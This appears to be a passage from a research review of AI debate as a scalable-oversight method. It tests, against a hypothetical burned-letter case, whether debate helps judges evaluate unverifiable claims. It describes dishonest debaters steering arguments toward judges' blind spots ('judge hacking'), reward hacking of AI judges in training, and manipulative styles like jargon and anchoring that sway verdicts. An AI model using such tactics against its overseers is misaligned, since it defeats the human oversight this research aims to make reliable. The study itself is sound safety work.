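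The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Reducing that share to one half means overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. If an argument has twenty steps that must all hold, changing one at random always overturns the conclusion, but each step has only a 5% chance of being changed, so ρ is 20. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels in the tree. With three levels, that factor is 64 for the drug claim and 8,000 for the twenty-step argument.

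If the only arguments available are unstable, the protocol rejects them, even when they are right. Buhl and colleagues describe this result as no answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept it because they think people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. An honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice when stability fails, so the stability condition makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

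### Is the case of Hale's letter stable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect empirical science and legal arguments to be stable with a small ρ, because both combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. By their definition, many circumstantial cases should qualify. Suppose nine records bear on the letter, seven suggest that it called off the sale, and the majority decides. Reversing the verdict requires changing three of the seven, so ρ is 7/3, lower than for the drug. If only five records suggested this, one change would be enough and ρ would be 5, so a close case is less stable than a lopsided one. A chain of inferences from a single record is less stable than either case if it has more than five steps.

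Stability limits how much the structure of an argument magnifies the judges' mistakes, but not how many mistakes they make. Suppose they misread each of the nine records 30% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the seven-to-two case comes out wrong about 23% of the time. If they tend to coincide, it can come out wrong as often as 70% of the time and still count as stable. There is some reason to expect mistakes to coincide in Hale's case, because Orme is behind both the diary and the ledger entry, and a judge who misunderstands her will probably misread both.

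A single subclaim can also depend on a precise number. With starting odds of 1 to 3, and 60% of buyers cancelling quickly after a withdrawal, the ledger makes "yes" more likely than "no" only if fewer than 20% cancel that quickly without one. A debate about the ledger could therefore narrow to whether that rate is below 20%. This counts as one yes-or-no claim, so the argument around it may be very stable. Someone can count the cancellations if the bank's books survive, but without the books a judge has no good way to tell 15% from 25%, and the whole verdict depends on their guess.

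In that case the protocol still returns an answer. It withholds one when the argument is fragile or when the prover can't answer its own subclaims, but here Alice can answer the subclaim by predicting what the judges will say. The judges' ignorance doesn't affect the result, because the theorem assumes that whatever they say is correct.

### Twenty-three bits

Debate can require very little checking. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read to decide a debate correctly. They prove that debate can efficiently decide a problem exactly when this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

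For a computation made of simple logical operations, called gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The verifier reads which gate he chose, what Alice wrote for it, and what she wrote for its two inputs. With about a million gates, the verifier reads 20 bits to identify the gate and 3 more to check it. With about a billion, it reads 33 bits in total.

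This should encourage a supervisor with little time, but the verifier in the proof never makes a mistake about those 23 bits, because it knows what each kind of gate does and can read the original input. If a human opinion replaces the gate, a verifier that reads so little has no other evidence for catching a wrong answer. If the judge has a 40% chance of getting that one question wrong, the verdict also has a 40% chance of being wrong, even if the million other steps are consistent. The debaters also decide between them which question the judge will face.

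### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

This choice gives a dishonest debater an opening that random errors alone would not. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call exploiting systematic errors in a judge's decisions "judge hacking". In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) show that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they call urgently for solutions. In a 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argued that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. He proposed juries as a partial remedy but warned that they can amplify any bias the jurors share.

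For example, suppose judges are right 70% of the time on four fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. If questions arrive at random and 101 judges err independently on each one, their majority will be right about 80% of the time, because it will almost always get the easier questions right and the harder ones wrong. But a debater who can steer every dispute to a harder question will get the wrong verdict from this majority almost every time, compared with 80% of the time from a single judge.

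Judge hacking already happens in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models trained on an AI judge's feedback, concludes that it is the default outcome with current models and protocols unless trainers restrict the debaters. Length limits of up to 150 words prevented it, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error, which is a drawback when the judge needs the explanation. The experiments measured mathematical ability, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. In a case like the burned letter, there is no known answer to compare with, so nobody would see a drop in accuracy.

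Irving proposed a partial defence in a 2025 post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The defence assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which. Bob may then overwrite the oracle's answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every such set of errors.

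Irving points out that this fraction is hard to measure, because people may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters mostly ask them questions from the other 1%. In the comments, a reader asked how to estimate ε by experiment when the important questions have no known answers. One reply suggested paying for larger teams of experts to get better answers, or raising ε until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little. Larger teams might settle how often buyers cancel loans, but they still would not have read Hale's letter.

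The reader also worried that Bob could overwrite every answer that matters to one narrow question, since those answers are a tiny share of the answers to all questions. Letting him do so would be far too strict a test for ordinary knowledge, though it might be about right for Hale's letter. Alice couldn't prove that the letter called off the sale or that it didn't, so neither claim would pass. But the test would also block claims about the letter that good circumstantial evidence supports, unless that evidence drew on too many kinds of question for Bob to overwrite them all.

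Carro and colleagues tested the jury proposal on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Groups that voted after reading a debate went from 43.1% correct to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence. Discussing the debate afterward didn't help. In the groups that discussed it, 63.0% of judges were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

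Juries of AI models did less well. Panels of seven were not reliably more accurate than panels of three, whether they voted or discussed the case. The researchers had instructed nearly equal numbers of models to hold true and false beliefs about the topic, so the panels started with shared errors that voting can't remove. Discussion sometimes made things worse. In three-member panels built from one model, judges who were alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those alone in holding the wrong one corrected it only 17.7% of the time. With different models on the panel, the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, although that reversal was not statistically significant. Diversity had a clear effect in panels of seven, where discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect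 of the models from that of the personas.

The debaters in this study argued for fixed statements and couldn't search for their judges' weak points, so the results don't show how a jury would fare against a debater determined to exploit them. The statements also concerned published facts, which some jurors may have partly known and could have used when voting. Seven different models judging Hale's letter would read the diary and the ledger in seven ways, but no juror would know anything more about what he wrote.

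## Whether debate improves accuracy when the judge sees no evidence

The judges in Carro and colleagues' debates about little-known technologies had no documents, quotations or data, only what the debaters told them. Few debate experiments have worked this way. Even here, a good result is relevant to Hale's burned letter only if the judges knew almost nothing about the subject beforehand, because the equal-value proof does not rule out debate helping a judge who knows something relevant.

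### Hidden stories and certified quotations

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested one-turn and then two-turn debates, with people as debaters and judges. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues had more success a year later. Their 19 participants included 12 members of a university debate team, and the judge decided when each debate should end. The judges began with almost no idea of the answer, giving each side a 45% to 55% chance of being right in 91% of debates. They were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods worked equally well, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). In the later study by Khan and colleagues, in which language models debated, human judges were right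 up to 88% of the time.

Much of the benefit to judges came from the quotations. Kenton and colleagues point out that, in Khan and colleagues' data, quotations alone helped judges more than quotations combined with arguments. Extra rounds of debate made no difference, so the judges seem to have gained little from the debaters' exchange.

Quoting more text doesn't always lead to a more accurate verdict, though. Michael and colleagues' consultants quoted more new text per round than two debaters did together (402 characters against 362), but their judges were less accurate. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. In a debate, an opponent would have had every reason to quote it. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, it quoted about a third as much new text per round, and debate lost its advantage,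 with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. The most likely explanation is that opposed debaters help a judge mainly by choosing evidence, since each looks for passages that weaken the other's case.

Debaters' ability to quote the story can also support claims they make without a quotation. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could trust a claim the opponent had not challenged, because the opponent had read the same story and could have exposed a lie. As in Lipman and Seppi's theorem, this works only if the opponent can produce an authentic line from the story.

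### Questions that the judge can work out

Kenton and colleagues wanted to test debate when the gap between debater and judge doesn't come from a hidden text. Their "extractive" tasks come with an article that the debaters can quote but the judge cannot read. Their "closed" tasks have only a question and two possible answers. The study had three extractive tasks, five closed ones and one involving images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and four AI models served as judges.

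On extractive tasks, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering unaided. All four judges were most accurate when they could read the article.

Debate also beat consultancy on closed tasks, but whether it beat the unaided judge depended on the judge model. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than alone (p = 0.037), while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did worse after a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. The benefit of debate was small or absent for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Kenton and colleagues consider the most informative cases because those judges were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them.

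Even a large benefit would have been weak evidence that debate helps with uncheckable facts, because judges can work through many of these problems themselves. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong, 12 about logic puzzles and 12 about popular misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made its own reasoning error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case. Half of the errors about misconceptions came from ambiguous questions. Only one of the 24 verdicts depended on something the judge could not have settled without outside information.

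On the closed tasks, all the debating models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. But this advantage did not clearly grow as the debaters became more persuasive, and better debaters barely raised the judge's accuracy. Optimists hope that lies become harder to defend, relative to the truth, as both sides improve, but these results don't show that.

### COVID-19 claims and citations the judge could not open

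Factual claims about the world are closer to Hale's letter, because a judge can't work out by reasoning alone whether droplets from ordinary speech stay in the air for eight minutes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims like this about COVID-19. The judges were people with mainstream views of the pandemic and people sceptical of vaccines and masks. Each judge said whether a claim was true, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then answered again.

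The debaters cited web pages, which the judges could not open. The researchers had collected both accurate pages and misinformation for every claim, so the debater arguing the false side also had pages to cite. For the judges, a citation was therefore just another assertion they could not check.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained roughly seven percentage points from debate.

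The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks because the debate judges were a selected group with some practice. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The seven-point rise doesn't have this problem, since it compares the same judges' answers before and after the debates, but a less careful group might have gained less.

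These judges also knew something about the subject from living through the pandemic, and they were right 63% of the time without help. That knowledge probably affected the consultancies too. When the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge switched to the right answer in 75% of sessions. When the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge switched in 51%. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, even though no opponent challenged them when they argued for the wrong one. Judges may have compared what they heard with what they remembered, or GPT-4o may argue better for the answer it would otherwise give. Accuracy still didn't rise overall, because more judges started with the right answer than with the wrong one.

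Debate did make the judges' confidence more useful. Under the quadratic scoring rule, where lower is better, someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The judges scored 0.272 before a debate and 0.231 after it. Consultancy worsened their scores from 0.266 to 0.335, because the judges grew more confident without becoming more accurate.

Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about the climate, but only with AI judges. A truthful consultant raised these judges' accuracy and an untruthful one lowered it sharply, while debate changed it less than either consultant did. The result is weak evidence about human judges or about facts that judges cannot check. The AI judges had probably read a good deal about the climate during training, and 146 of the 184 claims were true, so a judge who called every claim true would have been right 79% of the time.

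### Ten technologies and no sources

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that people were less likely to know about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. They wrote ten pairs of statements for each of ten subjects, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair without documents, over three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged one case and agreed not to look anything up.

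In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had paid for research into such flights and then abandoned them as unworkable. The honest debater brought up Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other debater argued that nobody had built a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

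Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant instead.

A final accuracy of 57.6% means that 53 of the 92 judges were right, when guessing would produce 46 on average. If all 92 had tossed coins, a result at least this far from 46 would occur about 18% of the time. The result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 47% to 67%, so this group alone cannot show that people who have read such a debate do better than guessing. Showing that would have taken about 56 right answers. An experiment would need roughly 340 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 57.6%.

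The rise from 41.3% is the result that Carro and colleagues report as statistically significant (p = 0.028), and how to interpret it depends on why the judges started so low.

### Starting below a coin flip

People who know nothing about a question should be right about half the time. These judges did worse before the debate, partly by design. About half of them held a false general belief about their subject, such as that no one had ever built a supersonic aircraft, and Carro and colleagues had written the false statements to fit those beliefs. Before the debate, judges with a false general belief were right 20% of the time, and the others 62%. Luck may also have lowered the starting figure, since two other groups, recruited in much the same way, started at 52.0% and 50.5%.

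Because initial accuracy was below 50%, it could have risen even if the debates didn't help people identify the truth. If the debates had merely confused all 92 people and each had answered again by tossing a coin, accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to 50% on average, an apparent gain from debate of nearly nine points.

The judges didn't do that, because only 23 of them changed their answers. If those 23 had been a random sample of the judges, 13 or 14 would have switched from wrong to right and 9 or 10 from right to wrong, raising accuracy to about 46%. Instead, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. Of the judges who had been wrong, 35% changed their answers, compared with 11% of those who had been right. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

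Judges who started with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, so they did learn something true from the debates. But a trainer who relied on their verdicts could have done at least as well by flipping a coin. If judges start out badly misled, a debate can correct many of their errors and still leave their verdicts too unreliable to use.

The two other groups make the final level clearer. They also read a debate and answered before discussing the case with either other people or AI models.

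| What people did | Number of people | Right before | Right after | Range the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 47–67% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 54–71% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 45–63% |
| All who read a debate | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 53–64% |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 38–60% |

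In the combined experiments, 190 of 324 people were right after reading a debate. Guessing would produce a result this far from half only about twice in a thousand tries, and the combined group started near 50%, so a low start no longer explains the improvement. However, the combined figure joins separate experiments after the fact and covers only ten topics. The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy could also still be chance, because the consultancy group was so small.

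Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, but the sample was again too small to rule out guessing. If the figure is accurate, it suggests that readers formed a correct general belief that helped them judge more than the debated statement.

The best estimate is that people judging debates without sources were right about 59% of the time. With certified quotations, accuracy was at least 84%. The questions and debaters differed, so the 25-point gap is only a rough measure of how much quotations help.

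### What the judges brought with them

Even 59% is probably too high an estimate for a case like Hale's burned letter, whose contents nobody remembers. The judges saw no evidence, but some of them must have heard of Concorde. When the honest debater mentioned it, they could recognise a fact they already knew, like the judge who remembered Hale's order for millstones.

One of the experiment's rules also made lying harder. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep its argument consistent with a general position, so that two models trained to be truthful would not end up saying the same thing in different words. The debater who denied the ban on supersonic flights therefore had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. Without this rule, it would have admitted that Concorde existed and disputed only what the American government had done about it, which few judges would remember.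 The debater opposing the man who said he had played Fortnite would have had the same option.

The debaters may also have been bad at lying for reasons unrelated to the rules. Kenton and colleagues warn that their models had been trained to be honest, among other things, which could weaken the debater defending a falsehood. The same is presumably true of Claude Opus 4.5. A model that had learned to win debates by any available means might not have this weakness.

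The judges' confidence fits the idea that some of them recognised facts. Carro and colleagues report that, in the groups that read a debate, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but those who were at least 85% confident, a little over a quarter of them, were right 75.0% of the time. A trainer might do well to use only the confident verdicts, as long as the confidence came from something the judge knew. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, people without feedback followed whichever adviser sounded most confident, and a judge of Hale's letter would be in a position closer to theirs.

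### AI judges that already knew the answers

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, most of which were already accurate without them. GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before a debate and 90.4% after, a significant improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. GPT-4o and two Gemini models barely changed. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

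The training data for these models probably included most of the facts, so their results show how debate affects a judge that has already been trained on the answer. Debate had little effect on the accuracy of a strong judge. Gemma's accuracy fell almost to chance, apparently because the model could not reliably tell sound arguments from fluent ones.

The researchers then tried to create ignorance by instructing the models to hold a true or a false general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%. The instructions asked the models to reason from an assigned view but also to revise it if they met strong reasons, so these figures may mostly reflect how each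 model resolved that conflict. The instructions also don't remove what a model has already learned about a topic such as mirror life, so it differs from a person who has never heard of it.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and helps less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. That would explain why certified quotations were so effective in the hidden-story experiments. In debates without evidence, however, the judge can't check the information and has to decide whether to take a debater's word for it.

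### Checking a claim or taking someone's word for it

The clearest evidence comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 study of programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, solved the problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. The critic had no assigned side, so it could support a solution it judged correct. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

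In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, the critic raised the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have accepted. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

In the successful pairings, unlike the failed ones, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if a critic says that a program gives the wrong output for an empty list, one judge might trace the program with that input, while another might weigh the critic's report against the proposer's assurances without testing it.

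The researchers reviewed transcripts to see which of these the judges were doing. In the three successful pairings, judges worked things out for themselves in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. In the unsuccessful pairings, adding a critic seems to have made the judges less likely to check the solution themselves. gpt-oss-20B checked it in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. When the critic gave only an opening statement, the rates were even lower, at 16% and 25% respectively.

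Even a diligent judge of Hale's letter must treat every statement as testimony, because there is no evidence to check it against. If the critic was useful because its points could be checked, a debate about the letter offers no comparable benefit.

The experiment doesn't establish that, however, because the two conditions failed in the same pairings. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, so a judge who believed everything the critic said would also have gained nothing. Testing whether testimony alone can help would require a critic that knows much more than the judge and a judge that believes what the critic says. None of the five pairings was like that, although it is the arrangement closest to debating a fact the judge can't check. The researchers also call it a hypothesis that their findings extend to subjects where no program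 can verify the answer.

Taking a knowledgeable speaker's word can work well if the speaker is sincere. If a critic is right 80% of the time and the judge alone would be right 60% of the time, the judge gains 20 percentage points by agreeing with the critic. In Kenton and colleagues' closed tasks, a consultant that could choose its own side chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong, but because it was usually right, they did at least as well as judges who heard a debate. The debate judges rejected more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

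Debate loses this advantage because the two speakers contradict each other and the judge can't take both at their word. To choose between them, the judge needs a sign of sincerity that a liar can't copy.

The study found no benefit from further argument either. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same answer 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw the rebuttals that followed the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues also found that three rounds were no better than one. These results fit Irving's observation that current models can't sustain a long argument. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, however, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who had stopped after a single round, which suggests that a good reply can matter. But those replies could include quotations, which is impossible in the case of the burned letter.

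A more direct test would keep Michael and colleagues' hidden stories but remove the certified quotations. Science fiction works well here because judges can infer little about an invented world from what they know of the real one, and their accuracy already starts near 50%. According to the equal-value proof, it would stay there if the liars were perfect. Any accuracy above that level would measure how often real liars give themselves away, and repeating the test with stronger debaters would show whether this happens less often as debaters improve.

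## Whether judges find the truth when all the evidence is circumstantial

A judge who can read the diary and the ledger is better off than one who has only the debaters' word about Hale's letter. Both sides accept the same facts but disagree about what those facts imply. The closest test of this situation is the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, in which judges were right about half the time.

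### One set of facts, two suspects

In one of the four stories, a rich hostess named Eleanor leaves a diamond necklace on her bed and finds it gone after a dinner party. Two guests, Fiona Duncan and Colonel Barrow, had each left the room during drinks. Both had things in a hall closet with a view of the bed.

One debater accuses Fiona, who brought a purse and wore the kind of pointed heels that dent thick carpet. The other accuses the colonel, whose coat had very large pockets. According to the story's author, Fiona did it. Her accuser can argue that her heels would have marked the bedroom carpet, and that the colonel's coat was hanging in the closet at the time. The colonel's accuser can reply that he could have slipped the necklace into the coat there, and that Fiona's purse was in the same closet. The text given to readers says that such heels leave marks and that Eleanor looked over the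 bedroom carefully, but not that she found any marks.

Each debate has six turns. The two sides first recount the facts that suit them, then accuse their suspects, then rebut each other. Each judge read one debate of about 600 to 830 words, never saw the story and could not ask questions. Liu and colleagues paid judges a small bonus for picking the side that accused the real culprit. After removing people who failed a check or read implausibly fast, they had 369 judges.

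Every story had one plain debate and sixteen in which one side used a manipulative style, which makes 68 debates in all.

### How often the judges were right

The study's main result concerns the manipulative styles, but its appendix also reports judges' accuracy without them. In the plain debates, 24 of 32 judges were right when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 13 of 40 were right when it spoke second, for a total of 37 of 72, or 51%. Because the sample is small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 63%. In the manipulated debates, 153 of 297 judges were right, about the same share. These judges had real facts but did no better than people who judged closed questions with no evidence.

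The experiment had no consultancy condition and no group that read the facts without a debate. The website that published the stories, 5 Minute Mystery, offers a rough substitute, because its readers vote on whether each suspect is guilty. The table counts only the guilty votes for the culprit and for the innocent suspect used in the debate, and gives the culprit's share of them. The figures for human judges cover the 242 whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The last column shows how six AI judges did on the plain debate.

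| Story | Side accusing the culprit | Readers' guilty votes for the culprit | Human judges right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | Spoke first | 84% | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| The Diamond Necklace | Spoke first | 53% | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Spoke second | 86% | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| The Missing Briefcase | Spoke second | 58% | 29% | 3 of 6 |

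Readers of the full stories favoured the culprit in all four, giving the culprit 70% of their votes on average. The comparison is loose because these readers had chosen to read mysteries and could also vote for other suspects. Still, it suggests that the stories contained more clues to the culprit than the debates conveyed.

Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect with the best balance of guilty over innocent votes as the culprit's rival. The task was easier than this suggests, because three of the four rivals still had more innocent votes than guilty ones, and only the colonel was a close competitor. In the trophy story, the rival was a wrestler who was on stage in front of the whole school when the trophy disappeared.

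Two other design choices probably hurt the honest side more. An AI model scored each side's debating out of 30, and the researchers regenerated any debate in which either side scored below 27. If false cases are harder to argue well, discarding the weak ones removes some of the advantage that debate is supposed to rely on. The debates were also scripted, with each rebuttal answering a fixed summary of the opposing accusation, so the honest side could not exploit a careless phrase or press an awkward question, as the debaters in Barnes and colleagues' physics exercises could. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people struggle to choose between two polished readings of the same facts, but weaker evidence about live debates, in which one side can follow up on what the other says.

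### The advantage of speaking first

Across all the debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues say that balancing the speaking order let them estimate this effect without confounding. But they fixed the order within each story, so the true side always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the trophy and briefcase stories. If the trophy and briefcase stories were harder for some other reason, the same gap could appear.

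The votes give some reason to think the order mattered. Website readers found the two pairs about equally difficult, with average shares of 68% and 72% for the culprit, while the human judges averaged 69% on the first pair and 40% on the second. The AI judges, reading the same plain debates, did worse on the first pair (5 of 12) than on the second (8 of 12). So neither the stories nor the wording of the debates seems to have put the culprit's accuser at a disadvantage that everyone noticed. With two stories in each order, though, one badly argued debate could account for much of the difference. Running every debate in both orders would have settled whether the order mattered.

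A trainer could do the same to cancel the bias, but the judgments may then carry little useful signal. In the plain debates, accuracy was 75% when the true side went first and 32.5% when it went second, which averages to 54%.

### Styles that moved verdicts

The manipulated debates used four styles. In *anchoring*, a debater keeps measuring everything against one opening fact. In *fallacy oversight*, the debater relies on a flawed argument, such as pretending there are only two possible explanations. In *jargon*, the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language, and in *verbosity*, the debater makes the same case at greater length.

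Judges picked the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used one of these manipulative styles, and 49.7% when the opponent did. Half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the average shift towards the side using the style. The styles helped debaters whether they were arguing for the right answer or the wrong one. Judges were right about 60% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit used one, and about 43% when the other debater did. Estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

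An average attempt at manipulation would presumably have a smaller effect than the 8.6 points, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulative side and moved none away, and regenerated the rest. A debater trained to win would go through a similar selection, however, since training reinforces whatever works on the judge. The verbose debaters also had an extra supporting reason, so their judges heard more evidence as well as more words.

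When the researchers rewrote one side's turns in these styles, they left the other side's turns unchanged, so nobody pointed out the false choice or translated the jargon. In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, the opponent is supposed to do this. The experiment shows that style can sway a judge when the opponent ignores it, but not how much of the effect would remain if the opponent replied.

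Judges who recognized the manipulative side were about as accurate as those who did not. About 30% of judges who read a manipulated debate correctly identified that side. They sided with it less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were right 52% of the time, against 51% for the others. The manipulative side was telling the truth half of the time, so distrusting it led to about as many wrong verdicts as it prevented. Many judges also saw manipulation where there was none, with 49% reporting some in the plain debates, compared with 55% in the manipulated ones.

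Even judges who chose one of the top two points on a seven-point confidence scale were right less than half the time. Confident judges did much better in Carro and colleagues' debates, perhaps because some recognised facts they already knew. No judge could do that here, because the necklace was fictional. A trainer who kept only the confident verdicts would probably gain nothing in a case like Hale's.

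### Judges who cited physical evidence

Two researchers sorted the judges' written explanations by the kind of evidence each relied on. The 56 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other 186. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards physical evidence might help them, but note that the association doesn't establish this.

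This gap is poor evidence for giving physical traces extra weight, though there are good reasons to do so, which the historical sciences have worked out in some detail. All but three of the 56 were judging the quarterback or the necklace, the two stories on which people did best anyway. Within those two stories, the figures are 77% for people who cited physical evidence and 61% for those who didn't, so about half of the original gap disappears.

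The remaining advantage of citing physical evidence comes entirely from the necklace story, where 29 of 34 people who cited it were right, compared with 4 of 16 who cited something else. In the quarterback story, 63% of those who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 76% of those who cited something else. The main physical clue in the necklace story was the effect of Fiona's heels on the carpet, which pointed to the culprit. Someone who had chosen Fiona for any reason would naturally explain that choice by mentioning the heels, while someone who had chosen the colonel would mention his opportunity to reach the bedroom. Relying on physical evidence could mislead judges in a story where the physical clue pointed to an innocent person.

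Relying on physical evidence also did not keep judges from being swayed by style. In manipulated debates, judges who relied on it sided with the manipulative debater 69% of the time, slightly more than the 62% among all judges who explained their verdicts.

### Solving the stories without a debate

The four stories come from *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022), a test for AI models built from 191 stories. Each story is about 1,200 words long and usually has four or five possible answers. Website readers had attempted each one nearly 2,000 times, and on their first try they chose the right answer 47% of the time, compared with 24% for random guessing. The ten best solvers got 80% to 90% right. GPT-4 got 27% right when it answered at once and 38% when it reasoned step by step.

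GPT-4 got only 83% even when Del and Fishel gave it the mystery author's own explanation of the solution. They suspect that some of the mysteries are badly defined. The briefcase story, on which just 29% of the debate judges were right, seems to be one of them. A thief in his forties, famous for his disguises, is posing as one of four train porters. The author rules out an elegant, well-mannered porter because he forgot a passenger's name and became flustered, and picks a reserved one whose uniform was well pressed. A careful person could weigh those clues the other way, so being right about this story means agreeing with its author. That is a problem for the experiment, but it is realistic for circumstantial evidence, since even a good judge will often be wrong when the evidence is weak.

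Models have improved a great deal since then. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 of the mysteries to a range of newer models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 73%. The stories and their solutions have been online for years, so its training data may have included some of them. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) used cases from a detective board game and asked models to answer in their own words as the clues arrived in stages. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of a human comparison group to about the top 5%, although they did less well on the longer cases.

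The difficulty seems to lie in combining many clues. Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a system that picks from fixed options without writing out any reasoning. It chose the right explanation in 88% of short, everyday cause-and-effect problems but solved only 36% of the mysteries. Debate is meant to help by having someone draw out the few clues that matter. But in Liu and colleagues' stories, the two debaters drew out different clues, and the judge then had to weigh one selection against the other.

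As with closed questions, accepting a sincere model's answer may work better than holding a debate. A person who accepted Gemini's answer would be right about 73% of the time with four or five suspects, while the debate judges were right 51% of the time with only two. The two figures come from different samples of stories, but the gap is wide.

Replacing the human judge with a model might bring back the problem of speaking order in another form. Salimi and colleagues gave eight models the evidence about a series of cyberattacks in four to six instalments, and asked after each instalment which group was responsible. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one. A judge that settles on a theory after the opening speech will get little from the rebuttals. However, the researchers switched off or minimised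 the models' extended reasoning, so the test may understate what they can do.

### A hidden role

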